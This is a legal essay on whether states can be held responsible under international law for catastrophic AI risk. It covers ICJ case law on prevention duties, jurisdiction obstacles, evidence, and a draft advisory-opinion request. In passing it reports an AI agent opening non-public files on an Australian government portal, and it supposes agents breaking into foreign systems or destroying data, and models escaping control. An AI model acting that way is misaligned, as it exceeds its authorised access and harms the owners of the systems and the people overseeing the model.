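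The Court held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but that it breaches this duty only when the genocide begins. If the genocide never happens, a state that did nothing to stop it is not responsible, however reckless it was. The Court relied on Article 14(3) of the responsibility articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs.

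If the same rule applies to AI, a government could let its companies take any risk, and no other state could complain until the catastrophe had started. Coco and Dias go further and find a breach of the no-harm duty only after the harm has occurred and the host state has failed to compensate the victim. They wrote their chapter in 2021, and the ICJ has since weakened that position by accepting in its climate opinion that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no harm.

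The Court did not explain how this fits with *Bosnia v. Serbia*. The best explanation is probably that the obligations differ. Article 14(3) applies to a duty to prevent "a given event", such as a genocide. The 2001 prevention articles also require states to minimise a risk, which exists before any harm does. A Columbia Law School commentary on the climate opinion similarly describes the no-harm rule as an obligation to act in a particular manner, without guaranteeing a result. On this view, a state breaks its duty when it fails to act with the necessary care. Under General Comment 36, a state can likewise violate the right to life even if the threat does not kill anyone. A respondent would reasonably object that the duty to prevent genocide is also one of conduct, yet the Court required a genocide to have occurred before it would find a breach. Until the judges address this objection, a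 claim that a state broke the general duty of prevention before any harm occurred will be uncertain.

A claimant can largely avoid the problem by relying on narrower duties, such as the duty to assess a risk. In 2010, in *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform a joint river commission before authorising mills on its border with Argentina, although Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation caused unlawful pollution. That duty came from a treaty, but the court reached a similar result under customary law in 2015. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua failed to prove that sediment from the road had caused it significant harm, but the judges held unanimously that Costa Rica had violated its obligation to carry out an environmental impact assessment before building the road.

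The 2015 judgment requires a state to check, before starting an activity, whether it risks significant harm to another state. If it does, the state must assess the impact. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the states that might be affected and consult them in good faith, where this is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the risk. A state can breach any of these duties even if the activity harms no one.

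This also avoids many of the difficulties of claims brought after harm has occurred. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) says that scholars of responsible AI have neglected questions of compensation and attribution, especially for harm across borders. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) points to machine-learning models whose internal processes are hard to understand. Even if no one can show why such a system did something, a claimant can easily show that a government never asked for an assessment.

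### A training run without a safety assessment

Suppose a government lets a company train a model much more capable than any existing one without requiring a safety assessment, and no harm results. If *Bosnia v. Serbia* governs the case, the government has not breached its duty to prevent a catastrophe, because none occurred. But if the reasoning in the road case governs, the government was in breach as soon as training began without an assessment.

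The claimant would first have to extend the duty to assess from the environment to AI, then show a risk of significant harm. In the same 2015 judgment, the Court found that Nicaragua did not have to assess its own dredging of the river because the dredging carried no such risk. The judges could, by contrast, infer the road's danger from its length, its position along the riverbank and the likelihood of storms. For AI, the claimant would cite the UN panel's finding that the main risk factors for loss of control came together in 2026, along with the developers' own statements about biological weapons. This evidence seems enough to require at least a preliminary check, although a government could reply that it concerns other models.

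It would also not be enough for the government to show that the company tests its models voluntarily. Under the prevention articles, the state itself must ensure that someone assesses the risk before it gives permission, so it would at least have to require the tests and look at the results. Later tests would not be enough either. Costa Rica commissioned several studies after work on the road began, but the judges held that the assessment must come first. A state might instead plead urgency because a rival was about to overtake it. Costa Rica claimed that an emergency excused it, but the judges found no emergency.

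Winning on this point would achieve little. In *Pulp Mills* the Court left the content of an assessment largely to each state's own law, so a government could comply with a fairly superficial one. Costa Rica's only sanction was the Court's declaration that it had acted wrongfully. The duty to notify would be weaker still, because the prevention articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. A government could claim that this exception covers most of what other states would want to know about a frontier AI model.

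## A state's lawsuit over AI risk, condition by condition

Suppose a small island state with no AI industry believes a foreign government is letting a company train dangerous models without a risk assessment. The island state has not yet suffered any harm. It wants the ICJ to declare that the foreign government has broken the duty of prevention, or whichever other obligation fits best, and to order that government to regulate the company. Since *Belgium v. Senegal*, a state has had a respectable argument that it may make such a complaint on everyone's behalf.

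Before the judges consider any of this, they will ask whether the respondent has agreed to be sued, whether the two governments were already in dispute when the claimant applied to the court, and whether the claim depends on the conduct of a third state that is not taking part. Claimants have lost on each of these points in cases about obligations that they said were owed to all states.

### Consent

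The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 over atrocities that it accused Rwandan forces of committing on its territory. It relied partly on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had made a reservation to that article when it joined. The Congo argued that the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, so a reservation that excluded the Court's jurisdiction had to be void. The ICJ (2006) agreed that the ban is peremptory and that the Convention's obligations are owed to everyone. But it held that neither fact gives the Court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented, and that no peremptory norm requires a state to accept its jurisdiction in a genocide dispute.

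The Congo also pointed to a speech by Rwanda's justice minister, who told a UN commission that "past reservations not yet withdrawn" would shortly be withdrawn. The judges thought this too vague to bind Rwanda because she mentioned neither the Genocide Convention nor a date. A state suing over AI risk should expect the same answer if it relies on a minister's promise at a summit that his country would welcome international oversight of its AI companies.

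Sudan got even less far against the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which it accused of complicity in genocide against the Masalit, a people of West Darfur, by supporting a militia. Sudan filed its case on 5 March 2025 and asked for provisional measures. It argued that the UAE's 2005 reservation to Article IX was vague and might be invalid. In its order of 5 May, *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the ICJ found the reservation clear, gave effect to it and struck the case off its list.

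The judges refused the measures by fourteen votes to two but removed the case from the Court's list by only nine to seven (ICJ, *The Court rejects Sudan’s Request for the indication of provisional measures*, 2025). Five judges therefore thought the Court could not order interim measures but still wanted to keep the case open. The Court added that the UAE must obey the Genocide Convention whether or not it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. That is correct, but Sudan could not enforce that obligation at the Court. An AI case with an equally weak basis for jurisdiction could be dismissed within weeks, before anyone had submitted evidence about AI, and the respondent would probably call the dismissal a vindication.

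A state can sue on the basis of another state's optional clause declaration only if it has made one too, and the respondent can rely on the reservations in either declaration.

If the respondent has not consented, the claimant can still file and invite it to accept the case. The Marshall Islands did this in April 2014 when it sued the nine states it said had nuclear weapons, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. It could invoke declarations against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. It invited the other six, including the United States, China, France and Russia, to consent, and the ICJ (2016) notes that none did. France has accepted such invitations from the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti, but those cases concerned French criminal proceedings. A case about a strategic technology would be much harder for any government to accept.

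### Possible respondents

The table shows how a claimant could sue some of the states that matter for AI. It includes the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on, and the UAE because it is building very large AI data centres.

| State | Optional clause declaration | Relevant reservations | Treaty clauses a claimant might use |
|---|---|---|---|
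| United States | None since 1986 | Its specific consent is needed for each case under the Genocide Convention | Friendship treaties with certain states, for disputes about those treaties |
| China | None | Rejects Article IX of the Genocide Convention | None that fits AI risk |
| United Kingdom | Yes, last amended in 2017 | Excludes disputes with present and former Commonwealth members, claims without six months' written notice, claimants whose own declaration is less than a year old, and most disputes about nuclear weapons | Genocide Convention, with no reservation to Article IX |
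| France | None since 1974 | None to Article IX of the Genocide Convention | Genocide Convention |
| Netherlands | Yes | Excludes facts more than a hundred years old | Genocide Convention, with no reservation to Article IX |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Rejects Article IX of the Genocide Convention | None that fits AI risk |

The two countries with the most powerful AI developers are therefore out of reach, unless the claimant has a suitable friendship treaty with the United States. The United Kingdom, the home of Google DeepMind, is the most promising respondent, but its reservations exclude claims by Commonwealth members. These include many of the most likely claimants, such as Vanuatu, Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda, which led the campaigns for climate opinions. Costa Rica and the Marshall Islands are not members, and both made their declarations years ago.

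The British notice requirement is also an obstacle, because a claimant must give six months' warning and the UK has reserved the right to change its reservations with immediate effect. The British government could use those six months to exclude disputes about AI. The United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states three days before Nicaragua sued it in 1984. The attempt failed because the US declaration had promised six months' notice of any such change, but the UK has made no such promise.

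Governments have often reacted to a lawsuit by narrowing or withdrawing their consent. France ended its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States withdrew its declaration after the Court ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case. Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea in 2015, a year after it lost the whaling case. The UK added its reservation on nuclear weapons and its notice requirement soon after the Marshall Islands' case ended. A withdrawal blocks later cases but not one already before the Court. The first lawsuit over AI may therefore prevent later ones, which is a good reason not to file a badly prepared case.

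### Treaty clauses that might cover AI

Most treaties with a plausible link to AI risk give a claimant no way to reach the Court on its own.

The Genocide Convention is an exception, but genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and a government that regulates AI companies carelessly has no such intent. The treaty would matter if someone used AI to commit genocide, but it does not cover accidents, however many people die.

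The Biological Weapons Convention has no court clause. Its parties promise to consult one another about problems, and a party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, the UK, France and Russia each have a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a dispute go to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is probably the best treaty on the merits for a state suing over AI risk, but it has no court clause either. The Council of Europe's AI convention also lacks one and leaves disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means that the parties choose.

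Under the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, either party to a dispute can demand arbitration if negotiation fails. If they cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration, either can go to the ICJ. But a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins, as many have done with similar clauses in earlier UN treaties on crime. The convention has not yet entered into force, and the United States was not among the countries that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

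The convention's content is also a problem. Parties must make intentional hacking a crime and help one another investigate it. A government would breach the convention if it had no such law or refused without a valid reason to share evidence, but probably not if it let a company train an unsafe model. And if an AI agent broke into a foreign computer without being told to, prosecutors would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent.

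The United States concluded many of its friendship treaties in the 1950s and 1960s, with countries including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Togo. These treaties let either side take disputes about them to the ICJ. They protect each country's citizens and companies in the other, and many also guarantee freedom of commerce between the two. Iran used such a treaty to sue the United States over its 1987 and 1988 attacks on Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the court held that the guarantee covered only commerce actually taking place between the two countries' territories. Iran lost on that point because the attacks had not interfered with any such commerce.

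Togo has almost no AI industry, so it comes fairly close to the hypothetical claimant, and its treaty with the United States has a clause that could bring that country before the Court. But Togo would need to claim harm to its trade with the United States or to its citizens' property there. Fear of a worldwide catastrophe would not be enough. Treaties of this kind also usually make an exception for essential security interests, which an American government would certainly invoke for frontier AI. The United States could also end the treaty, as it did with Iran's. It announced that termination in October 2018, on the same day the Court ordered provisional measures against it.

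### A dispute before filing

The Marshall Islands had consent from three of its nine respondents but still did not get a hearing on the merits. The ICJ held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the claimant positively opposed its views. In principle, the dispute must already exist on the day the case is filed.

Two public statements were the main evidence against the UK. In September 2013, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister urged all nuclear weapon states to step up their efforts towards disarmament. In February 2014, at a conference in Mexico, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. This was much closer to an accusation, but the UK was not at the conference, and neither statement mentioned it by name. According to the judgment's headnote (ICJ, 2016), the statements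 also gave no details of British conduct. The judges split eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote to dismiss the case, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. The cases against India and Pakistan failed by nine votes to seven.

In his dissenting opinion, Judge James Crawford objected that the Court had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed at the time of filing. He called the awareness test a new requirement with no basis in the earlier case law. The majority's decision seems harsh, because the UK plainly disagreed with the Marshall Islands by the time of the hearings, and the Court had said in *Congo v. Rwanda* that it should not penalise a procedural defect that the claimant could easily fix. The Marshall Islands could have written to London and filed again if the UK had not made a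 new reservation on nuclear weapons.

The Court does not require a formal diplomatic protest, and a claimant relying on optional clause declarations need not negotiate first unless one of the declarations says so. But an AI claimant would be foolish to depend on speeches. Its first diplomatic note should do what the Marshall Islands' statements did not:

- It should go to the respondent's foreign ministry and accuse that state by name.
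- It should identify each obligation separately and give the facts that breach it, for example that the law lets a named company start a training run above a certain size without showing anyone a risk assessment.
- It should ask for particular measures and a reply by a fixed date, because the Court can treat silence as opposition, as it did with Myanmar.
- If the respondent is the UK, it should also announce that the claimant intends to go to the ICJ unless the two governments reach a settlement, and the claimant should then wait at least six months.

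A second note is worth sending even if the first gets a friendly answer. A government that hosts AI companies might well reply that it shares the claimant's concerns and takes AI safety seriously. Australia argued similarly in *East Timor*, a case that Portugal brought against it over a treaty with Indonesia, saying that there was no dispute because it had always recognised the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. The ICJ (1995) rejected this because Portugal had made specific complaints and Australia had denied them. The second note should therefore ask whether the respondent accepts that international law obliges it to require risk assessments. If the respondent says no, or says that voluntary testing is enough, there is a dispute.

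The claimant should also keep the correspondence up to date. If a developer announces a much more powerful model between the note and the application, a short supplementary note would prevent an argument about whether the dispute covers that model. The Gambia waited only a month after its note to Myanmar, but waiting longer does little harm when the danger is not immediate.

### An absent third state

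In 1943 German forces removed gold belonging to the National Bank of Albania from Rome. After the war, France, the UK and the United States had to decide who should get it. An arbitrator found that it had belonged to Albania, but the UK wanted it as part payment of the damages Albania owed for the *Corfu Channel* incident. Italy wanted the gold as compensation for a wrong it said it had suffered under an Albanian law of January 1945. Italy sued the three governments at the ICJ and then asked the judges whether they could hear the case, which is unusual for a claimant.

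The ICJ (1954) held that it could not decide whether Italy should have the gold, because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. Albania's interests would have formed "the very subject-matter of the decision". Lawyers call this rule the *Monetary Gold* principle.

Portugal's case against Australia failed for this reason. Portugal had been the colonial power in East Timor until Indonesia invaded in 1975. In 1989 Australia signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between Australia and East Timor, and Portugal argued that this violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. Portugal and Australia had both accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction through optional clause declarations, but Indonesia had not. The ICJ agreed that the obligation to respect self-determination is owed to all. But to judge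 Australia's conduct, it would have had to decide whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor and so entitled to make the treaty, and it could not do that without Indonesia's consent.

The judges distinguished an earlier case in which Nauru, a tiny Pacific state, sued only Australia over phosphate mining done while Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly administered the island. The Court let that case continue because it did not need to determine the responsibility of New Zealand or the UK first, even though a finding against Australia might have had implications for them.

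The AI claimant is in much the same position as Nauru if it complains only about the respondent's own rules. Whether the UK requires British developers to assess risks does not depend on whether the United States or China has broken the law. The UK would still raise the objection, as it did against the Marshall Islands, when it argued that the other nuclear powers had essential interests in the case and were not there. It might say that the danger comes from a race between companies in several countries and that British rules alone would achieve nothing. That is an argument about what measures are reasonable, and it does not require the judges to find that anyone else acted unlawfully. (They never ruled on the British objection in 2016, because the case had already failed. Crawford thought it was a matter for the merits.)

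The objection would be much more serious if the claimant sued a supplier. For example, a claimant might sue the Netherlands, which has the most open declaration in the table, over Dutch chip-making equipment that contributes to reckless AI development in the United States. If the claimant accused the Netherlands of helping the United States break international law, the judges would first have to decide that the United States is breaking it.

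Nicaragua's pending case against Germany raises almost exactly this problem. Nicaragua sued on 1 March 2024, accusing Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its political, financial and military support for Israel (Aydogan, 2026, *International Court of Justice to hear Germany's objections*). Germany filed preliminary objections in October 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits, and the judges heard arguments from 7 to 10 September 2026.

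Germany's lawyers told the Court that it would have to decide whether Israel's conduct was lawful before it could judge Germany's, and that Israel had not consented. They also argued that no dispute had existed when Nicaragua filed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*. The *Statement by the Government of Nicaragua on ICJ Hearings vs Germany*, printed in Orinoco Tribune, summarises Nicaragua's reply that its claims concern Germany's independent obligations, so Israel is not an indispensable party. The judges have begun deliberating but have not announced a ruling.

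The outcome depends partly on how widely the Court reads the *Monetary Gold* principle. University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany*, a blog post, contrasts a narrow version, based on *Monetary Gold*, with a wider one, based on *East Timor*. In *Monetary Gold*, Italy was really seeking compensation from Albania, whereas Nicaragua seeks none from Israel. In *East Timor*, the Court said that it could not act whenever its judgment "would imply an evaluation of the lawfulness" of an absent state's conduct. The Court quoted both cases in 2023, when it considered Venezuela's objection that the UK was missing from a border case brought by Guyana, and some may read that as support for the wider version.

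Germany seems to have the better argument on complicity, because a state cannot be complicit in a genocide that nobody committed. The claim about failing to prevent genocide may have the same problem, since under *Bosnia v. Serbia* a state breaches that duty only if a genocide takes place. One judge went further and thought that Israel's absence prevented the Court from deciding any of Nicaragua's claims (ICJ, 2024).

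If Germany wins, the judgment will make it very difficult to sue states that supply chips, equipment or money to AI developers elsewhere. It should only slightly weaken a claim that a state failed to require assessments from its own companies. If Nicaragua wins, supplier states will become more plausible respondents, and several of them have made optional clause declarations.

### If the claimant has already suffered harm

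In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as SBS News reported in September and The Straits Times in October. The intrusion affected the Australian government's own system, so Australia's position differs from that of the hypothetical island state.

If the intrusion involved a breach of an obligation that the United States owed to Australia, Australia would be an injured state under Article 42 of the responsibility articles and would not need to base its claim on common interests. It could claim compensation for itself. Because the injury was to the state directly, Australia would not first have to use the American courts, as it normally would if it were claiming on behalf of patients. It would still have to argue that the obligation existed, since governments disagree about whether merely reading files on a foreign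 government's computer violates that state's sovereignty.

Australia would then have to connect the intrusion to the American government, since the ICJ cannot hear a case against OpenAI. A private company's act normally counts as the state's own only if the company was exercising governmental authority, the state instructed or controlled it, or the state later adopted the act. The Court applies this rule strictly. In Nicaragua's case in the 1980s, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The American government usually has a much weaker connection to an experiment at OpenAI. The result might be different if an agent went astray during work that the government had ordered and was directing.

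So Australia, like the island state, would have to complain about what the American government itself failed to do. It would need to show that American officials knew, or should have known, that AI agents might break into foreign systems, and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. The American government could say with some justification that this risk was not obvious in June 2026, but it could hardly say so about a similar intrusion now, after the attack on Hugging Face.

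Australia also has no court that can hear its claim. It has made an optional clause declaration, but the United States has none in force, and the two countries have no friendship treaty with a clause giving the court jurisdiction. If the developer had been British, the UK's reservation for disputes with Commonwealth countries would have blocked the claim. An injured state can still negotiate or propose arbitration, which the United States and Canada used in their dispute over the smelter at Trail, but the other government has to agree.

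A state with a friendship treaty might do slightly better. Suppose an American developer's AI agent destroyed a Dutch company's data on servers in the United States. The treaty's guarantee of protection for Dutch property in the United States might cover the loss, and the Netherlands could then sue without further American consent. It would probably have to show that the company had already tried the American courts. But the case would concern only that company's property, so the judges could not use it to review American AI policy as a whole.

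### What a state could prove about a private laboratory

A claimant that gets past all these objections still has to prove facts about systems it has never seen. Some evidence is public, such as a country's laws, the test results developers choose to publish, and the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The judges would probably give the panel's reports considerable weight, as they did with the IPCC's.

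This may be enough to show that a government failed to require assessments. But to get an order against a specific training run, a claimant would need evidence that this does not provide, such as how likely the model is to escape control or what the company's unpublished tests found. The UK could also answer that its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. The claimant would struggle to dispute the quality of those tests without seeing the results.

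The ICJ cannot order a company to produce documents, but it can ask the respondent government for them and note a refusal. If the government replies that it does not have the company's test results, that helps the claimant, because it suggests that the government never asked for them. The judges may also draw inferences more freely, as they did against Myanmar, but in that case they had extensive UN investigations to work with, and no outside body has comparable access to the AI companies.

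The Gambia also sought evidence under an American law that allows a federal court to order a person or company in the United States to provide evidence for use in an international tribunal. It asked for Facebook's records of accounts linked to Myanmar's military. In September 2021 a magistrate judge in Washington ordered Facebook to hand over content it had taken down, but a district judge overturned that order in December because a federal privacy law protected the communications. Safety tests are not users' private messages, so that obstacle would matter less for AI. The procedure could even help in a case against the UK, because Google DeepMind's parent company is American. But the American judge has discretion to refuse, and the company would surely object that its tests contain trade secrets.

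Experts could help the judges interpret whatever evidence emerged. The Court can appoint its own, although it seldom does. In *Pulp Mills* it complained that the parties had their scientists appear as counsel, so nobody could question them as witnesses. A state suing over AI risk should call independent researchers as witnesses from the start, and perhaps former employees of the laboratory, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. But many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies concerned.

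National security will probably be the hardest obstacle. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ asked the UK for its ships' orders. The UK refused, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A government that had classified a laboratory's test results would no doubt cite that precedent.

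## A request for an advisory opinion on AI risk

An advisory opinion has no respondent, so the United States and China could not stop the ICJ from considering a question about AI by withholding consent, as they can with a lawsuit. They would have to defeat the request in a vote or persuade the judges not to answer it.

### Proposals so far

No government or UN body seems to have proposed requesting an advisory opinion on AI risk. Web and news searches found no draft resolution and only one scholarly proposal, though they could easily miss a text circulated privately among diplomats.

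The only proposal is in *Autonomous Weapons*, an article by Jayamanne (2025) in a University of Aberdeen postgraduate journal. Jayamanne wants the Court to rule on weapons that can attack without human intervention, in either a lawsuit or an advisory opinion, and preferably before these weapons have completely replaced human soldiers. The model is the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. That opinion was inconclusive, so Jayamanne doubts that the Court would give a clear answer on autonomous weapons.

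No government appears to have taken this up. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC (2026) argues that humanitarian law already restricts these weapons but leaves some questions unanswered. Supporters of a new treaty have some reason to avoid the Court, because if it found existing law adequate, governments could use the opinion as an excuse not to negotiate.

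Lawyers who write about extinction risk have mostly considered options other than an advisory opinion. Druzin and colleagues invite others to work out what form AI regulation should take. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) treats the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, as a possible model for enforcing a future treaty.

### Which body could ask

The General Assembly is the obvious body to request the opinion, because no member has a veto there. In the Security Council, the United States and China could each try to veto the request. Some lawyers think the veto does not apply because a request is a procedural matter, but relying on that would be risky. The UN's Economic and Social Council has 54 members and no veto, and it can request opinions on questions within its field. It has done so only in disputes about the legal immunity of UN experts.

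Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has warned that AI could threaten humanity and called for "cast-iron guarantees", as Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. But neither he nor the UN Human Rights Council can request an advisory opinion.

Four specialised agencies have some connection with AI, and each could ask something narrower:

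- UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and has developed a method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. A recommendation is not a treaty, however, so the judges would have few obligations to interpret.
- The International Telecommunication Union could ask what its treaties require members to do to protect communications networks, for example against attacks by AI agents.
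- The World Health Organization could ask how the International Health Regulations, which require states to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, apply to a pathogen that someone designed with AI. If it asked whether a state may let companies release models that help people make pathogens, it would probably fail as it did over nuclear weapons.
- The International Labour Organization could ask about the safety of workers who use AI, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

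The Labour Organization asked the Court about the right to strike, and in 2026 the Court held that the organization's treaty protects that right, according to AP's *United Nations top court says right to strike is protected*. This shows that an agency can get a useful answer about its own treaty, but none of the four agencies has a mandate that covers loss of control over AI in general.

A new organisation might be able to request an opinion on AI risk. In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Völkerrechtsblog discusses a treaty-based version with the authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. If it became a UN specialised agency, the General Assembly could authorise it to request opinions, and a question about developers' safety would clearly fall within the scope of its activities. But states would have to create the organisation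 first, and they could leave safety out of its mandate.

### Counting votes in the General Assembly

Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly decides most matters by a majority of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. "Important questions" need a two-thirds majority, and the Charter lists recommendations on peace and security among them. The table shows what happened to four contested requests.

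| Subject of the request | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (1994) | 78 | 43 | 38 | 64% |
| Kosovo's declaration of independence (2008) | 77 | 6 | 74 | 93% |
| Chagos islands (2017) | 94 | 15 | 65 | 86% |
| Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory (2022) | 87 | 26 | 53 | 77% |

None of these requests won the votes of even half the UN's members. The Kosovo request passed with two fifths of members in favour because so many governments abstained. The nuclear request is the closest precedent for AI, since it concerned a strategic technology, and it is the only one that fell short of two thirds of the votes cast. With 43 states against, it would have needed 86 in favour.

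The General Assembly nevertheless treated it as adopted, which suggests that a simple majority would be enough for AI too. A request for legal advice is also not a recommendation. But the General Assembly can decide, by a simple majority, that another category of question requires a two-thirds majority, and opponents might well propose that. Sponsors would therefore be wise to seek twice as many supporters as opponents.

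Suppose 40 states voted against a request about AI, 60 abstained and 15 stayed away. If the remaining 78 voted in favour, they would easily win under a simple majority but fall two votes short of the 80 needed under a two-thirds rule. If only 25 states voted against, 50 votes in favour would be enough under either rule. Sponsors can therefore gain a lot by persuading reluctant governments to abstain, for instance by proposing a cautious text.

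Recent votes on AI were much less close. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, according to AFP's *UN General Assembly calls for guidelines on AI's risks, rewards*. In 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstentions (Perrin, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, 2025). In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2.

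A request for an advisory opinion would probably get less support than these majorities suggest. Governments can vote for guidelines, reports and a panel without accepting any new constraint, whereas a court might conclude that they must regulate their AI companies. *Advancing Public Interests through Advisory Opinions* (2023) also notes that political obstacles often limit what such requests can do for the public interest.

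The United States would almost certainly vote against a request. It prepared the March 2024 resolution and that October co-sponsored a draft on military AI, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), but it has since turned against UN involvement. In February 2026 only Paraguay joined it in opposing the appointments to the scientific panel. China is harder to predict. It wants the UN to have a larger role in AI and voted for the 2026 resolution on the climate opinion, but a duty to restrain developers would apply to Chinese companies too. It seems more likely to abstain than to vote in favour.

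### A specimen question

The wording of the climate request changed a good deal before the vote. Balyasnikova-Smith (2022), in *Vanuatu’s Proposed Request for an Advisory Opinion*, found at least three questions in a draft that referred to "the question" in the singular. The final version, resolution 77/276, had two. A request about AI could follow the same model:

> Having particular regard to the Charter of the United Nations ...

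The draft defines its scope by the harm and leaves the technology undefined. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), points out that there is no universally agreed definition of AI. A threshold based on computing power would be clearer, but it might be out of date before the hearings. The phrase "the most capable systems" is vague, but the judges would not have to decide whether any particular model qualifies.

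The second sentence of question (a) is more specific than anything in the climate request. Papadaki (2026) observes that the Court's interpretation of the climate questions determined the depth of its analysis, and the Court left many points in that opinion to later cases. Asking about assessment, supervision and notification would make a vague answer harder to give. A government can also breach these duties before any harm occurs. The drawback is that the judges could find that one of these duties does not exist, which would give governments an authoritative reason not to do what it would have required.

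Naming the sources of law does not bind the judges, but it makes those sources harder for participants to ignore. Verfassungsblog describes how some participants in the climate case urged the Court to interpret the question very narrowly and not be guided by its reference to human rights. Wealthy countries in that case fell back on existing treaties, according to TRT World's *Climate crisis poses 'existential threat'*. Governments that host AI developers could not do the same, so they would more likely argue that the lack of a treaty leaves them free to act as they choose. Naming the duty of prevention and the right to life would oblige them to address the general law. The draft omits the Council of Europe's AI convention because its exceptions are so wide that a government could cite them as evidence of how little states have agreed to do.

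Question (b) had to depart from the climate request, which asked about states that had already "caused significant harm". That wording would exclude nearly everything that matters about catastrophic AI risk. The draft instead asks about states that fail to meet their obligations, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The judges would then have to settle whether a state can breach a duty of prevention before any harm occurs, which has been uncertain since *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Question (b) would also lose votes because it is about liability. Sponsors could drop it, but the Court said which states may invoke a breach when it answered the equivalent climate question.

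It is hard to decide whether the request should include military AI. Military use may be the most dangerous use of AI, and the law of war is far more developed than the law on private laboratories. But including it would bring back the problem that split the judges in 1996, since governments would argue that their survival might depend on military AI. It would also break with how the General Assembly has divided the subject, since its March 2024 resolution left out military AI and its December 2024 resolution on the military domain left out civilian AI.

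The draft excludes only armed conflict, so the question would still apply if a defence ministry trained a model in peacetime and lost control of it. Governments that want an opinion on autonomous weapons could request one separately, and they would start with a larger majority and clearer law. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law all apply to such weapons.

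### What scientists could tell the judges

In the climate case the judges could rely on the IPCC, whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. A government that disputed the main findings before the court would have contradicted a text it had already accepted.

AI has nothing quite like this. Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report*, and governments do not approve its contents. The General Assembly chose the forty members of the UN's scientific panel, who serve in a personal capacity. This gives the panel some official standing, but governments do not approve its findings, and its mandate covers only non-military AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so a sceptical government could object that the two are not fully independent of each other.

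Scientists also agree much less about AI risk than about what emissions do to the climate. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey would help persuade judges that the concern is serious, but it measures what researchers believe rather than the danger itself.

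This matters less if the question is about precautions, because due diligence does not let a state wait for certainty. The UN panel's 2026 findings on loss of control would probably be enough to require some precautions. The judges would want to know how probable the harm is before deciding how strict those precautions must be, but nobody knows the probability. Judges in the climate proceedings could also measure national plans against an agreed limit of 1.5°C. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, so the most one could expect is a duty to investigate, assess and supervise.

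The judges could meet members of the panel before the hearings, as they met the IPCC's authors. They would find it harder to learn what AI companies know, because the companies have no right to take part in advisory proceedings and the governments that test their models could decide what to disclose.

### Whether it would be wise to ask

Very few countries have companies that train the most advanced models, but every country would be exposed if one of those models caused a catastrophe. In the climate hearings, states could argue about a danger that most of them had done little to create. A request about AI would give countries without such companies the same chance. It would also press the governments that host these companies to say publicly what they think the law requires of them. A host government could stay away, but the judges would then hear only its critics. If it took part, other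 states could quote its statements in later negotiations, and perhaps as evidence of customary law.

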